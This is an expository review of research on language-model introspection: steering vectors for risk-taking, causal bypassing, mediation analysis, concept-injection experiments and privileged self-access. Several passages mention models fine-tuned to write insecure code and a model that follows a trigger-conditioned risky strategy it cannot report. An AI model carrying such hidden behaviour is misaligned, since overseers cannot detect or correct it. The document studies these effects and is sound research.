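Bozoukov and colleagues then asked whether different habits share a representation. They trained copies of one model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, on the lotteries and on insecure code, and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, which they describe as near zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the larger values may reflect some weak relationship. But the similarities averaged almost exactly zero, so there is no sign of a consistent shared component.

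The vectors also did not work on each other's questions. Risk vectors produced a correct description of insecure coding in 18 to 22% of answers, and insecure-coding vectors produced a correct description of risk-taking in 10 to 11%. It is hard to say whether these figures reflect any transfer without the original model's rates for comparison.

In a third check, the researchers removed from each vector the component it shared with a vector for the other habit. The models still described themselves correctly in 92 to 100% of answers about risk and 82 to 87% about code. This check adds little to the comparison of directions, because even at a similarity of −0.27, removing the shared component leaves √(1 − 0.27²), or about 96%, of a vector's length.

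Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain. They suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing one unified sense of self. Their results are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if the model had a single self-model, because "I take risks" and "I write insecure code" are different claims, and a single self-model could update one without changing the other.

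To look for a single part of a self-model that marks different habits as the model's own, researchers would have to keep the habit the same and vary who has it. They could record how activations differ between "I take risks" and "she takes risks", and between "I write insecure code" and "she writes insecure code". If the same difference separated both pairs and also influenced what the model concluded about itself, it would be a candidate for that part. Two unrelated vectors for two unrelated habits neither support nor rule out such a part.

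### What the shared vector might represent

The vector that changes both choices and self-descriptions might activate a representation of the model's strategy, or it might activate a general concept of risk that affects whatever the model is doing, including answering questions about itself. The questions in these experiments make the second possibility hard to dismiss. For example, Bozoukov and colleagues asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety? Respond with a single word." A vector that made the word "risk" more likely everywhere would produce the right answer.

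*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* illustrates the same problem with a thought experiment. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", which is an ordinary way to start an answer, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true in a way, but the model had not registered anything about its own state before finishing it. The paper therefore requires a description to come from an internal representation of the state, not merely to translate the state into a word. It acknowledges that its experiments provide only indirect evidence of such representations.

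But the vectors made from choices must do more than make the model favour the word "risk", because saying it more often would not help the model pick the risky option when neither option is labelled as risky. Zhu and colleagues also made a vector from words alone, by comparing activations for words like "danger" and "gamble" with activations for words like "safety" and "caution". This vector had little effect on the model's choices, while those made from choices had a clear effect. This suggests that the vectors made from choices represent something closer to an attitude towards risk than to the topic of risk.

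*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes representations of what something is like from *evaluative representations*, which represent how favourable it is to the model in its current context. The paper trains a probe on two models' choices between tasks and reports a direction that it interprets as evaluative. In the gambling model, the riskiness of option A would be a descriptive property, and its attractiveness would be an evaluative one. Fine-tuning might have connected the two, so that whatever is risky becomes attractive to the model.

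That connection could produce correct answers without any representation of a strategy. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is a choice between a risky option and a safe one. A model that favours anything risky would answer "risk" for the same reason that it takes the $100 gamble. The model may therefore be treating the question as another gamble rather than as a request for a self-description, in which case the reuse test has not involved a second task.

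The answers to some of the other questions are harder to explain this way. One question told the model that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked which way. Another asked it to rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100. A model needs more than a preference for risky options to answer the first correctly, although a strong general association with risk might be enough.

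A single vector that changes both behaviour and self-description could still be the sum of two unrelated parts. Kocielnik and colleagues built combined vectors of this kind in models with no training on risky choices. They also found that vectors made from a model's own choices kept 92% of their effect on gambling after they removed the directions that changed its questionnaire answers. In those models, at least, gambling hardly depended on the directions that controlled self-description.

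Kocielnik's results seem to conflict with Wang's. Both groups obtained vectors from choices, but only Wang's changed the self-descriptions much. The groups used different models and different questions. Kocielnik used a questionnaire, while Wang asked the model whether it was risky or safe. Wang also trained the vector directly, which might have found a more general direction than Kocielnik's method did. Running both methods on one model with both sets of questions would show which difference matters.

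When steering changes a model's questionnaire answers, part of what looks like a changed self-description may be a change in how the model answers questions. Kocielnik and colleagues identified twelve "shortcut" directions to test whether different vectors were affecting a shared process of producing answers. After they removed these directions, the vectors that changed self-reports kept only about 65% of their effect. However, the researchers warn that the removal also changed the answers of models they had not steered.

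The best-supported explanation of the results on risk is therefore that fine-tuning activates a general representation the model already had, and that the model uses it both to choose and to answer questions. This would meet the condition of reuse, which has not been shown for Leela's caution. It would not meet the condition of self-attribution, because the representation could concern risk in general. The results on insecure code and the word game fit a similar explanation, but the evidence is weaker because the published figures cover only descriptions.

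Better questions could test this explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recommends questions whose answers a state cannot produce directly, so the model has to take a further step. The questions about the two banks are like this. A model that merely found risk attractive, or favoured the word, would have no reason to get both right. If adding the vector produced both correct answers, the model would be using its preference as a premise, though it might still be reasoning about AI systems in general.

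Researchers could also try to separate the two effects by training a vector to make the model choose risky options while penalising any change in how the model describes itself. If training easily found such a vector, the choices would not depend on anything that the descriptions also depend on. If every vector that changed the choices also changed the descriptions, despite the penalty, both would very probably depend on the same internal state.

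## How can one show that a self-report depends on the strategy it describes?

When fine-tuning on risky choices makes the gambling model say "I take risks", the statement would be true whether it draws on the same representation as the model's choices or was learned separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore asks for two properties in a self-report. A *faithful* report matches what the model does, and a *grounded* report depends causally on the state or process it describes. Comparing a model's answers with its choices tests only whether the answers are faithful. To test grounding, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes too.

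### Three routes to a true description

At least three causal structures could produce the gambling model's correct answer.

In a *direct readout*, the state that makes the model choose the risky option also causes its report. When someone asks about the model's attitude to risk, later parts of the network use that state to answer. Weakening the state would make the model choose more cautiously and describe itself as more cautious.

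In a *shared source*, training stores one representation, such as a preference for risk, which one process turns into choices and another turns into words. Disabling the first process, which compares gambles, would stop the risky choices but leave the report unchanged, whereas altering the stored preference would change both.

With *separate records*, training stores a tendency to choose risky options in one place and the description "risk-seeking" in another. The same examples produced both, but after training neither depends on the other. If researchers removed the tendency, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

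A direct readout is clearly grounded. A shared source also grounds a report about the preference, since the choices and the report both depend on that preference. But it would not ground a statement such as "I compare the prizes before I look at the odds", because this describes the process of choosing, which plays no part in producing the report. If the habit and its description are stored separately, the description is not grounded, even if it is accurate, and later training could change one without the other. Such training may have changed the description more than the habit in the models that Vaugrante's group retrained on correct trivia. Some of those models remained fairly harmful but no longer rated themselves that way.

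### Changing the report without going through the state

Fine-tuning changes both a model's behaviour and its self-description, but the second change need not depend on the first. In 2025 Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett warned that an intervention can make a self-report accurate without the reported state causing the report. They called this *causal bypassing*, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For example, training on risky choices might create a preference for risk and also strengthen an association between "I" and words like "bold". Every model trained this way would gamble and call itself bold, but the preference would not contribute to the report. Steering has the same weakness, since a vector that makes a model gamble may also make it more likely to write the word "risk".

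Bypassing is hard to check for when the state is as loosely defined as a preference. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a much simpler target, the activation of a single neuron at a particular word in a text. They fine-tuned models to report this number. On new texts, the reports of Llama 3.2 1B correlated closely with the true values.

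The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was running. If the model's report depended on the neuron, it should have changed to match the new value. It often did for neurons in the early layers, at words close to the question. But for neurons in late layers, at words further back, the reports matched the new values no better than chance. The model had apparently learned to predict the neuron's normal value from the text instead of using its actual value.

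Tang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. A model that reports altered values correctly but gets natural ones wrong is detecting a disturbance, not reading the signal. They therefore require models to report both kinds of value correctly. When they added altered values to the training, the models' reports followed such values much better and remained accurate on natural ones. This shows that models can learn to give grounded reports, but that training on correct answers alone does not guarantee them.

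A report can also match a state because the prompt causes both. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models saw a few sentences with labels computed from their own activations, then predicted the label for a new sentence. The sentences described good and bad actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you", and the labels came from a probe for ethical violations. Llama 3.1 models predicted the labels well above chance, but they could have done so by judging the action in each sentence.

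To rule out that possibility, Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels. Its readings still depended on the model's activations, but they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

### Measuring how much of the effect passes through the state

*Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate state. Suppose the gambling model rates its own willingness to take risks at 40 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 75 afterwards. The *total effect* of training on the rating is then 35 points.

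Researchers now ask the fine-tuned model the question again, but hold the state behind its risky choices at its untrained value. They get this value by running the original model on the same prompt and copying the relevant activations. Any rise in the rating that remains is the *direct effect*, which does not pass through the state. The part of the rise that disappears is the *mediated effect*, or indirect effect.

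Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the rating, where *t* is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original, and *m* is the value of the state, either trained (*M*₁) or untrained (*M*₀). Then:

- total effect = *Y*(1, *M*₁) − *Y*(0, *M*₀)
- direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*₀) − *Y*(0, *M*₀)
- mediated effect = *Y*(1, *M*₁) − *Y*(1, *M*₀)

The table shows two possible outcomes of this invented experiment.

| Rating with the state held at its untrained value | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Share of the total that is mediated |
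|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 33 | 33/35, or 94% |
| 73 | 33 | 2 | 2/35, or 6% |

If the rating drops to 42, nearly all of the change in self-description depends on the state, as expected from a direct readout. If it stays at 73, the description hardly depends on the state. Separate records would produce this second result, but so would a shared source if the researchers had held fixed only the state that turns the preference into choices. To distinguish the two, they would have to repeat the calculation on the stored preference, where a mediated share of 94% would point to a shared source.

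In medicine, a researcher cannot give a patient a drug and also observe how the patient would fare with the blood pressure they would have had without it. A UC Davis handout on mediation calls this a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines two situations that never occur together. Researchers have to infer that outcome from data, under strict assumptions about confounding that Pearl (2014) reviews in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. In a neural network, they can run the combination directly by setting an activation to a chosen value and letting the effects spread, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains is the same operation as an intervention in a causal model.

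The calculation still assumes that the researchers have found the whole state. If the network keeps a second copy of the preference, the report may depend on that copy, and the calculation will count its influence as direct. As in the lesion test, other components may also take over, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair. Both possibilities make a low mediated share weaker evidence that the report doesn't depend on the preference.

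A high share can also mislead if the researchers changed anything besides the state. If the activations they copy contain both the preference and a separate association between "I" and "bold", resetting them will remove both. The result might then be 94% even though the report depended only on the association. Before trusting the figure, researchers would need evidence that the copied activations do not contain both.

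The answer can also depend on which model receives the copied state. Instead of putting the untrained state into the fine-tuned model, researchers could put the trained state into the original model and measure how far the rating rises. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied gender bias in language models, calculated indirect effects this way. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that such an indirect effect and the direct effect are guaranteed to sum to the total effect only if the model is linear, and neural networks are not. In the invented example, the trained state might raise the original model's rating by only 10 points, although removing it from the fine-tuned model lowers the rating by 33. That would suggest that training had also changed how the model uses the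 state when it describes itself.

### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an experiment that seemed unusually hard to bypass. He told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To make the vector he injected for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words.

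At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own odd wording. In one trial he didn't count, the model started to deny noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was strange, and changed its answer.

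According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett considered the detection part of this experiment the strongest existing test against bypassing. A vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection, so it should not make a model report one unless something in the model registers the disturbance. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway.

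A less obvious bypass is that the vector might make the model more inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and two open models continued to detect injections without false positives. These results make this bypass an unlikely explanation.

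Injection might also make a model less sure of any answer. Since its usual answer to the question about injected thoughts is a firm "no", a less confident model would sometimes say "yes" without having detected anything. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the models did not say "yes" more often. But *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about 14 open models, argues that this check could miss a real shift. A model may be so certain that the Earth isn't flat that even a large push towards "yes" leaves its answer unchanged.

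The post therefore compared the scores that models assign to "yes" and "no" before they answer. Averaged over all 14 models, injection moved the answer about injected thoughts towards "yes" no further than it moved the answers to factual questions. Individual models differed greatly, and some shifted much more on the question about injected thoughts. In general, injection weakened strong preferences for either answer. Another test asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans, and they were about as likely to say "yes" when the injected concept was unrelated, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans.

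A reply in the comments pointed out that these experiments kept the vector active while the models answered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues had injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. By default, their Qwen model almost always denied the injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common. The vector was no longer active when the model answered, so it could not have pushed the model towards the right word at that point, although its earlier effects remained in the model's stored activations.

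### What exactly does the model detect?

A model's "yes" may depend on the injection and still mean only that something seems odd. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, it often classified these prompts as injections. With a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart either.

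In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar gap between detecting an injection and knowing its content. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at its best layer, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9% of the time. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct names also tended to appear later in its answers than wrong ones. Stopping the injection just before Qwen began to answer hardly changed the detection rate, but for injections at later layers, it made Qwen mention the right concept much less often.

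Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, and that steering then supplies the correct name in some trials. They also found a bias towards "yes" on questions that resembled the original one. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Under the same conditions, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't seem to account for every detection.

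Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, matched Lindsey's 20% success rate with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the larger model. However, that attempt tested layers 70 to 100, and Lederman and Mahowald had found that the same model detected injections most often at layer 30 and least often at layer 70. The choice of layer could explain much of the disagreement.

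Macar and colleagues examined how an injection changes Gemma 3 27B's answer. They found features in its later layers, which they call gates, that normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

The total effect in the mediation formulas is 39.5 percentage points, because Gemma never claimed a detection without an injection. The gates mediate 29.4 of these points, or 74%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection produced detections in up to 25.1% of trials, which is 64% of the total effect. The two percentages differ because the first calculation starts from runs with an injection and the second from runs without one.

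This is good evidence that Gemma's answer depends on an internal response to the injection. But the gates directly control whether Gemma outputs "no", so almost anything that changed its answer would have to act through them. Singh and colleagues note that the circuit could be detecting anomalies in general instead of monitoring Gemma's own states.

A bias towards answering "yes" would help a model less if it were asked where a concept was injected rather than whether one was. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also varied the position of the injection, and identified components that affect which position the model reports. A model that reports the right position must detect more than a general anomaly, though it may still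 be unable to identify the concept.

If both dogs and blows to the head make someone say "dog", causes alone don't settle whether the word means "dog" or "dog or blow to the head". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to systems that translate a network's activations into text. A report can be true or false about a state only if it is about that state, and being caused by the state isn't enough to make it so. In the injection experiments, vectors for bread, random vectors and peculiar prompts can all lead a model to report an injected thought. The report may therefore depend on the injection without being about it specifically.

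The gambling model's report "I take risks" should change when researchers alter the model's preference for risk and stay the same when they alter something else, such as its colour preferences. If any large enough disturbance made the model describe itself as bold, the description would depend on the model's internal state but would reveal little about its preferences.

Detecting an injected concept also doesn't show that a model can report other kinds of states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a direction for pain changed what models wrote. A small adapter learned to report the injected state without error, so the information was available where the model formed its answer. Yet models without this training couldn't reliably identify the state beyond what the text already revealed. An injected concept is also a temporary addition from outside, whereas a strategy lies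 in the weights and affects many choices. Testing whether reports about strategies are grounded therefore requires models that have learned a strategy.

### A model that could choose before it could report

Atkinson and colleagues studied this question with Plunkett's task, in which a model learns from examples to choose on behalf of fictional characters with randomly assigned preferences. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters, with no requests for self-reports in the training data.

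For each character, they compared the intended preferences (*p*), the preferences they inferred from the model's choices (*p̂*), and the preferences the model reported (*p̃*). They defined *decision performance* as the correlation between *p̂* and *p*, and *faithfulness* as the correlation between *p̂* and *p̃*. They then compared two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of one 32-billion-parameter model.

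| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model could already choose well for the characters but could barely describe their preferences. By the later checkpoint, its reports had improved greatly, while its choices were only a little better. Karmiloff-Smith observed the same order in children, who mastered a task before they could explain it, but not all language models follow it. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 4, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

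Faithfulness also depended on model size. All the Qwen models learned to choose well, but in this comparison only the largest began to report its new preferences faithfully. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, they progressively switched off the adapter's layers, starting from one end of the network and then from the other. At each step they measured how well the model's choices and reports matched the intended preferences. These matches changed five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one, which suggests that information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers. The change occurred at the same early location in a successful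 Gemma adapter.

The researchers think that the model already has processes for putting information into words, and that these processes can use a preference only if it appears early enough. A preference that appears in a late layer could still influence the choice between "A" and "B", but it would come too late for the earlier layers to turn it into a description.

One experiment controlled where a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, could store what it learned. When all 40 layers were trained, the model learned to choose according to a preference but not to report it. When only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained, its reports were far more faithful. Training only later layers produced faithfulness near zero or below, so the improvement didn't come merely from training fewer layers. This is strong evidence that where a model stores a preference affects its ability to report it, but it doesn't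 establish that the reports use the same stored information as the choices.

The unfaithful checkpoint also did better when the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered. They ran this test only once and didn't determine how the reasoning helped. The model might have imagined some choices and inferred the preferences from them. A report produced this way could depend on the process of choosing, but it would fail Lindsey's requirement that the influence stay inside the network, because the influence would pass through the model's own text.

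### Do choices and reports depend on the same components?

For a closer comparison, Atkinson and colleagues froze both checkpoints and added a second, much smaller adapter to each. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same data to learn the preferences of the same new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well and faithfulness was above 0.9 for the adapter on the later checkpoint but below 0.3 for the one on the earlier checkpoint.

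They then used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each component contributes to an answer without disabling the components one by one. They increased an adapter's strength gradually from zero to full, and at each step calculated how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each component's output. They used these sensitivities to divide the adapter's total effect among its components. This gave each adapter two lists of scores, one for choices and one for reports.

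If choosing and reporting use the same components to the same extent, the lists should have a high cosine similarity. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful group, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful group. This fits the idea that the unfaithful adapters stored the preference too late in the network for a report to use it.

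Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share. The matrices that mattered for choosing were therefore much more useful for reporting in the faithful group, as were the matrices that mattered for reporting when used for choosing.

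These results are evidence that separate records don't usually explain the faithful adapters' reports. They don't distinguish a direct readout from a shared source, because the same matrices could store a preference that two later processes use independently. They also don't show how much of a report's accuracy depends on the preference.

A more specific intervention could fill both gaps. Suppose one character, Prometheus, dislikes noisy hotels and likes large rooms. Researchers could use only his choices to look for the part of the model that stores his dislike of noise, then reverse that preference. If the model then reported that he liked noise and cared about room size as much as before, its report would depend on that particular preference. If his choices changed and the report didn't, the report would have come from something other than the preference that drives his choices.

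Researchers can compare components without understanding what the model says. Atkinson and colleagues point out that their measure would work even if a model reported its preferences in an unfamiliar language. The measure could eventually help with claims that nobody can check against behaviour, but researchers first have to validate it in cases where they know the right answer.

### Correct confabulators and borrowed preferences

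Similarity scores varied widely among the faithful adapters (standard deviation 0.26), and some overlapped with the unfaithful group's scores. So the method can distinguish the two groups on average but can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence of faithfulness, but a low score as only weak evidence against it.

They suggest that a faithful adapter with a low score might be a *correct confabulator*, which gives an accurate report through an ungrounded mechanism. Similarly, a shopper who doesn't know why she picked one jam over another may say "because it was cheaper", since that is why people usually choose, and happen to be right. She would have given the same answer if she had picked the jam for its label. A correct confabulator's report would likewise stay the same if researchers reversed the preference behind its choices. Until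 someone runs that test on the low-scoring adapters, it is possible that their reports are grounded and attribution patching missed the connection.

The comparison between groups has another weakness, because every faithful adapter was on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one was on the earlier checkpoint. The difference in similarity could therefore partly reflect the later checkpoint's longer training. The difference remained at 0.21 when the researchers took 10 pairs without applying the selection criteria, but this doesn't rule out an effect of longer training.

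Comparing characters within a single model avoids the problem. At checkpoint 1000, the model's reports of the 100 characters' preferences had low average faithfulness, but some were more faithful than others. Faithfulness correlated positively with similarity scores, but only at 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Similarity would then account for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues reasonably call this a sign of life, but the comparison that best controlled for training gave the weakest result.

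The preferences were unusually easy to report, because each consisted of five fixed weights and the model had to give only five numbers. Many strategies are conditional, such as "take risks only when the trigger appears", which Wang's model could follow but not report. A method that works for weighted sums may not work for these strategies. The evidence about shared components is also limited to small adapters on one Qwen model, because the Gemma experiments examined only where the preferences were located.

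Finally, the model was playing fictional characters, as in Plunkett's experiment. A single stored fact, that Prometheus dislikes noise, could cause both the model's choice of hotel and its report about that choice. The report would then be grounded in the preference behind the choice, even if the model did not treat that preference as its own.

Researchers could test this by asking the same model, in the third person, which hotel Prometheus would prefer and why. If those answers depended on the same components as the answers it gave while playing him, the shared representation would probably be knowledge about a character. They could also train a model on choices with no character in the prompt and compare its reports about itself with its predictions about another assistant. A representation that affected only the model's reports about itself would be a better candidate for an explicit self-model.

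## Is a self-description about this model or about models in general?

A chatbot that says it would admit a mistake may be right because it represents its own habits, or because it knows that AI assistants usually admit mistakes. Comparing its answer with its behaviour cannot separate these explanations, since the two would match either way. A better test compares its answer with the prediction of an outsider who knows about AI assistants but has no inside view of this one. Psychologists used outsiders in this way in the 1970s to study how people explain their own behaviour.

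### What outsiders could guess

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour without consulting whatever caused it. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when an interviewer suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

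Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women each read one version of a job applicant's file. The versions differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence such ratings. The researchers calculated the real effects by comparing ratings across versions.

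| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that excellent grades make someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common theories about what influences people. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

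Nisbett and Wilson proposed that an accurate self-report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description. This amounts to a test for *privileged access*, a way of knowing about oneself that outside observers lack even when they have the same evidence.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence about people is limited because they deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that people might sometimes have access to their reasons. Researchers who later reanalyzed the job-applicant experiment objected to its statistical tests and found that the readers did have some access. Comparison with outsiders is still a useful test, even if people would pass it more often than Nisbett and Wilson thought.

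### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues used a second language model as the outsider. They asked each model hypothetical questions about its own output, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be, and the model had to answer without writing the reply first. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, then tested it on types of prompt it had not seen in training. They trained the outsider on the same number of facts about the first model's behaviour.

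Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, because the model predicting the other hardly improved after about 10,000 examples.

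The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. It was therefore not just repeating memorised facts about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed on questions about long outputs, such as what the main character would be called in a story they would write.

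Self-simulation would give a model privileged access without an explicit self-model. The gambling model could predict that it would take the 5% chance of $100 by silently making the choice and using the result, without representing any general preference for risk. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared for a behaviour that is much more like a strategy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to hints or pushback, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same about Llama.

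Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether a model shows privileged access to itself by predicting its own behavior better than a different model can. Models that resemble each other tend to predict each other better, and every model resembles itself most, so a near twin would be a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model trained from different random seeds.

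They used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured a model's preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ directly as log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂), where *P* is the model's probability of producing the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model could access its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow a twin model's probabilities.

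After Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were, they found that models had no extra advantage in judging themselves. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no right continuation. Most models were good at grammar by both measures, yet the two measures never correlated above 0.25, even within one model. The knowledge of grammar that these models use to write seems largely separate from the knowledge they use to answer questions about grammar.

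This method could miss self-simulation. If a model's answers were based on its own probabilities, they would fit a twin's nearly identical probabilities almost as well. The fit should then weaken steadily as the other model becomes less similar. But when Song and colleagues grouped the models by how closely they were related, the average correlation was only 0.03 lower for unrelated models than for a model paired with itself, so self-simulation probably contributed little to these answers.

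The two studies are compatible. Only Binder's group trained models to predict themselves, and only Song's group used nearly identical models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models predict their own behavior better than other models can because their predictions and behavior rely on the same learned concepts, which doesn't require any awareness of how they process information.

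### Does introspection require an advantage over outsiders?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a weaker standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. A report can meet this standard even if an outsider could find out the same information.

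Comșa and Shanahan applied this definition to two examples. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this and was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. They therefore concluded that the description was not introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan's second example concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They accepted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected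 the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

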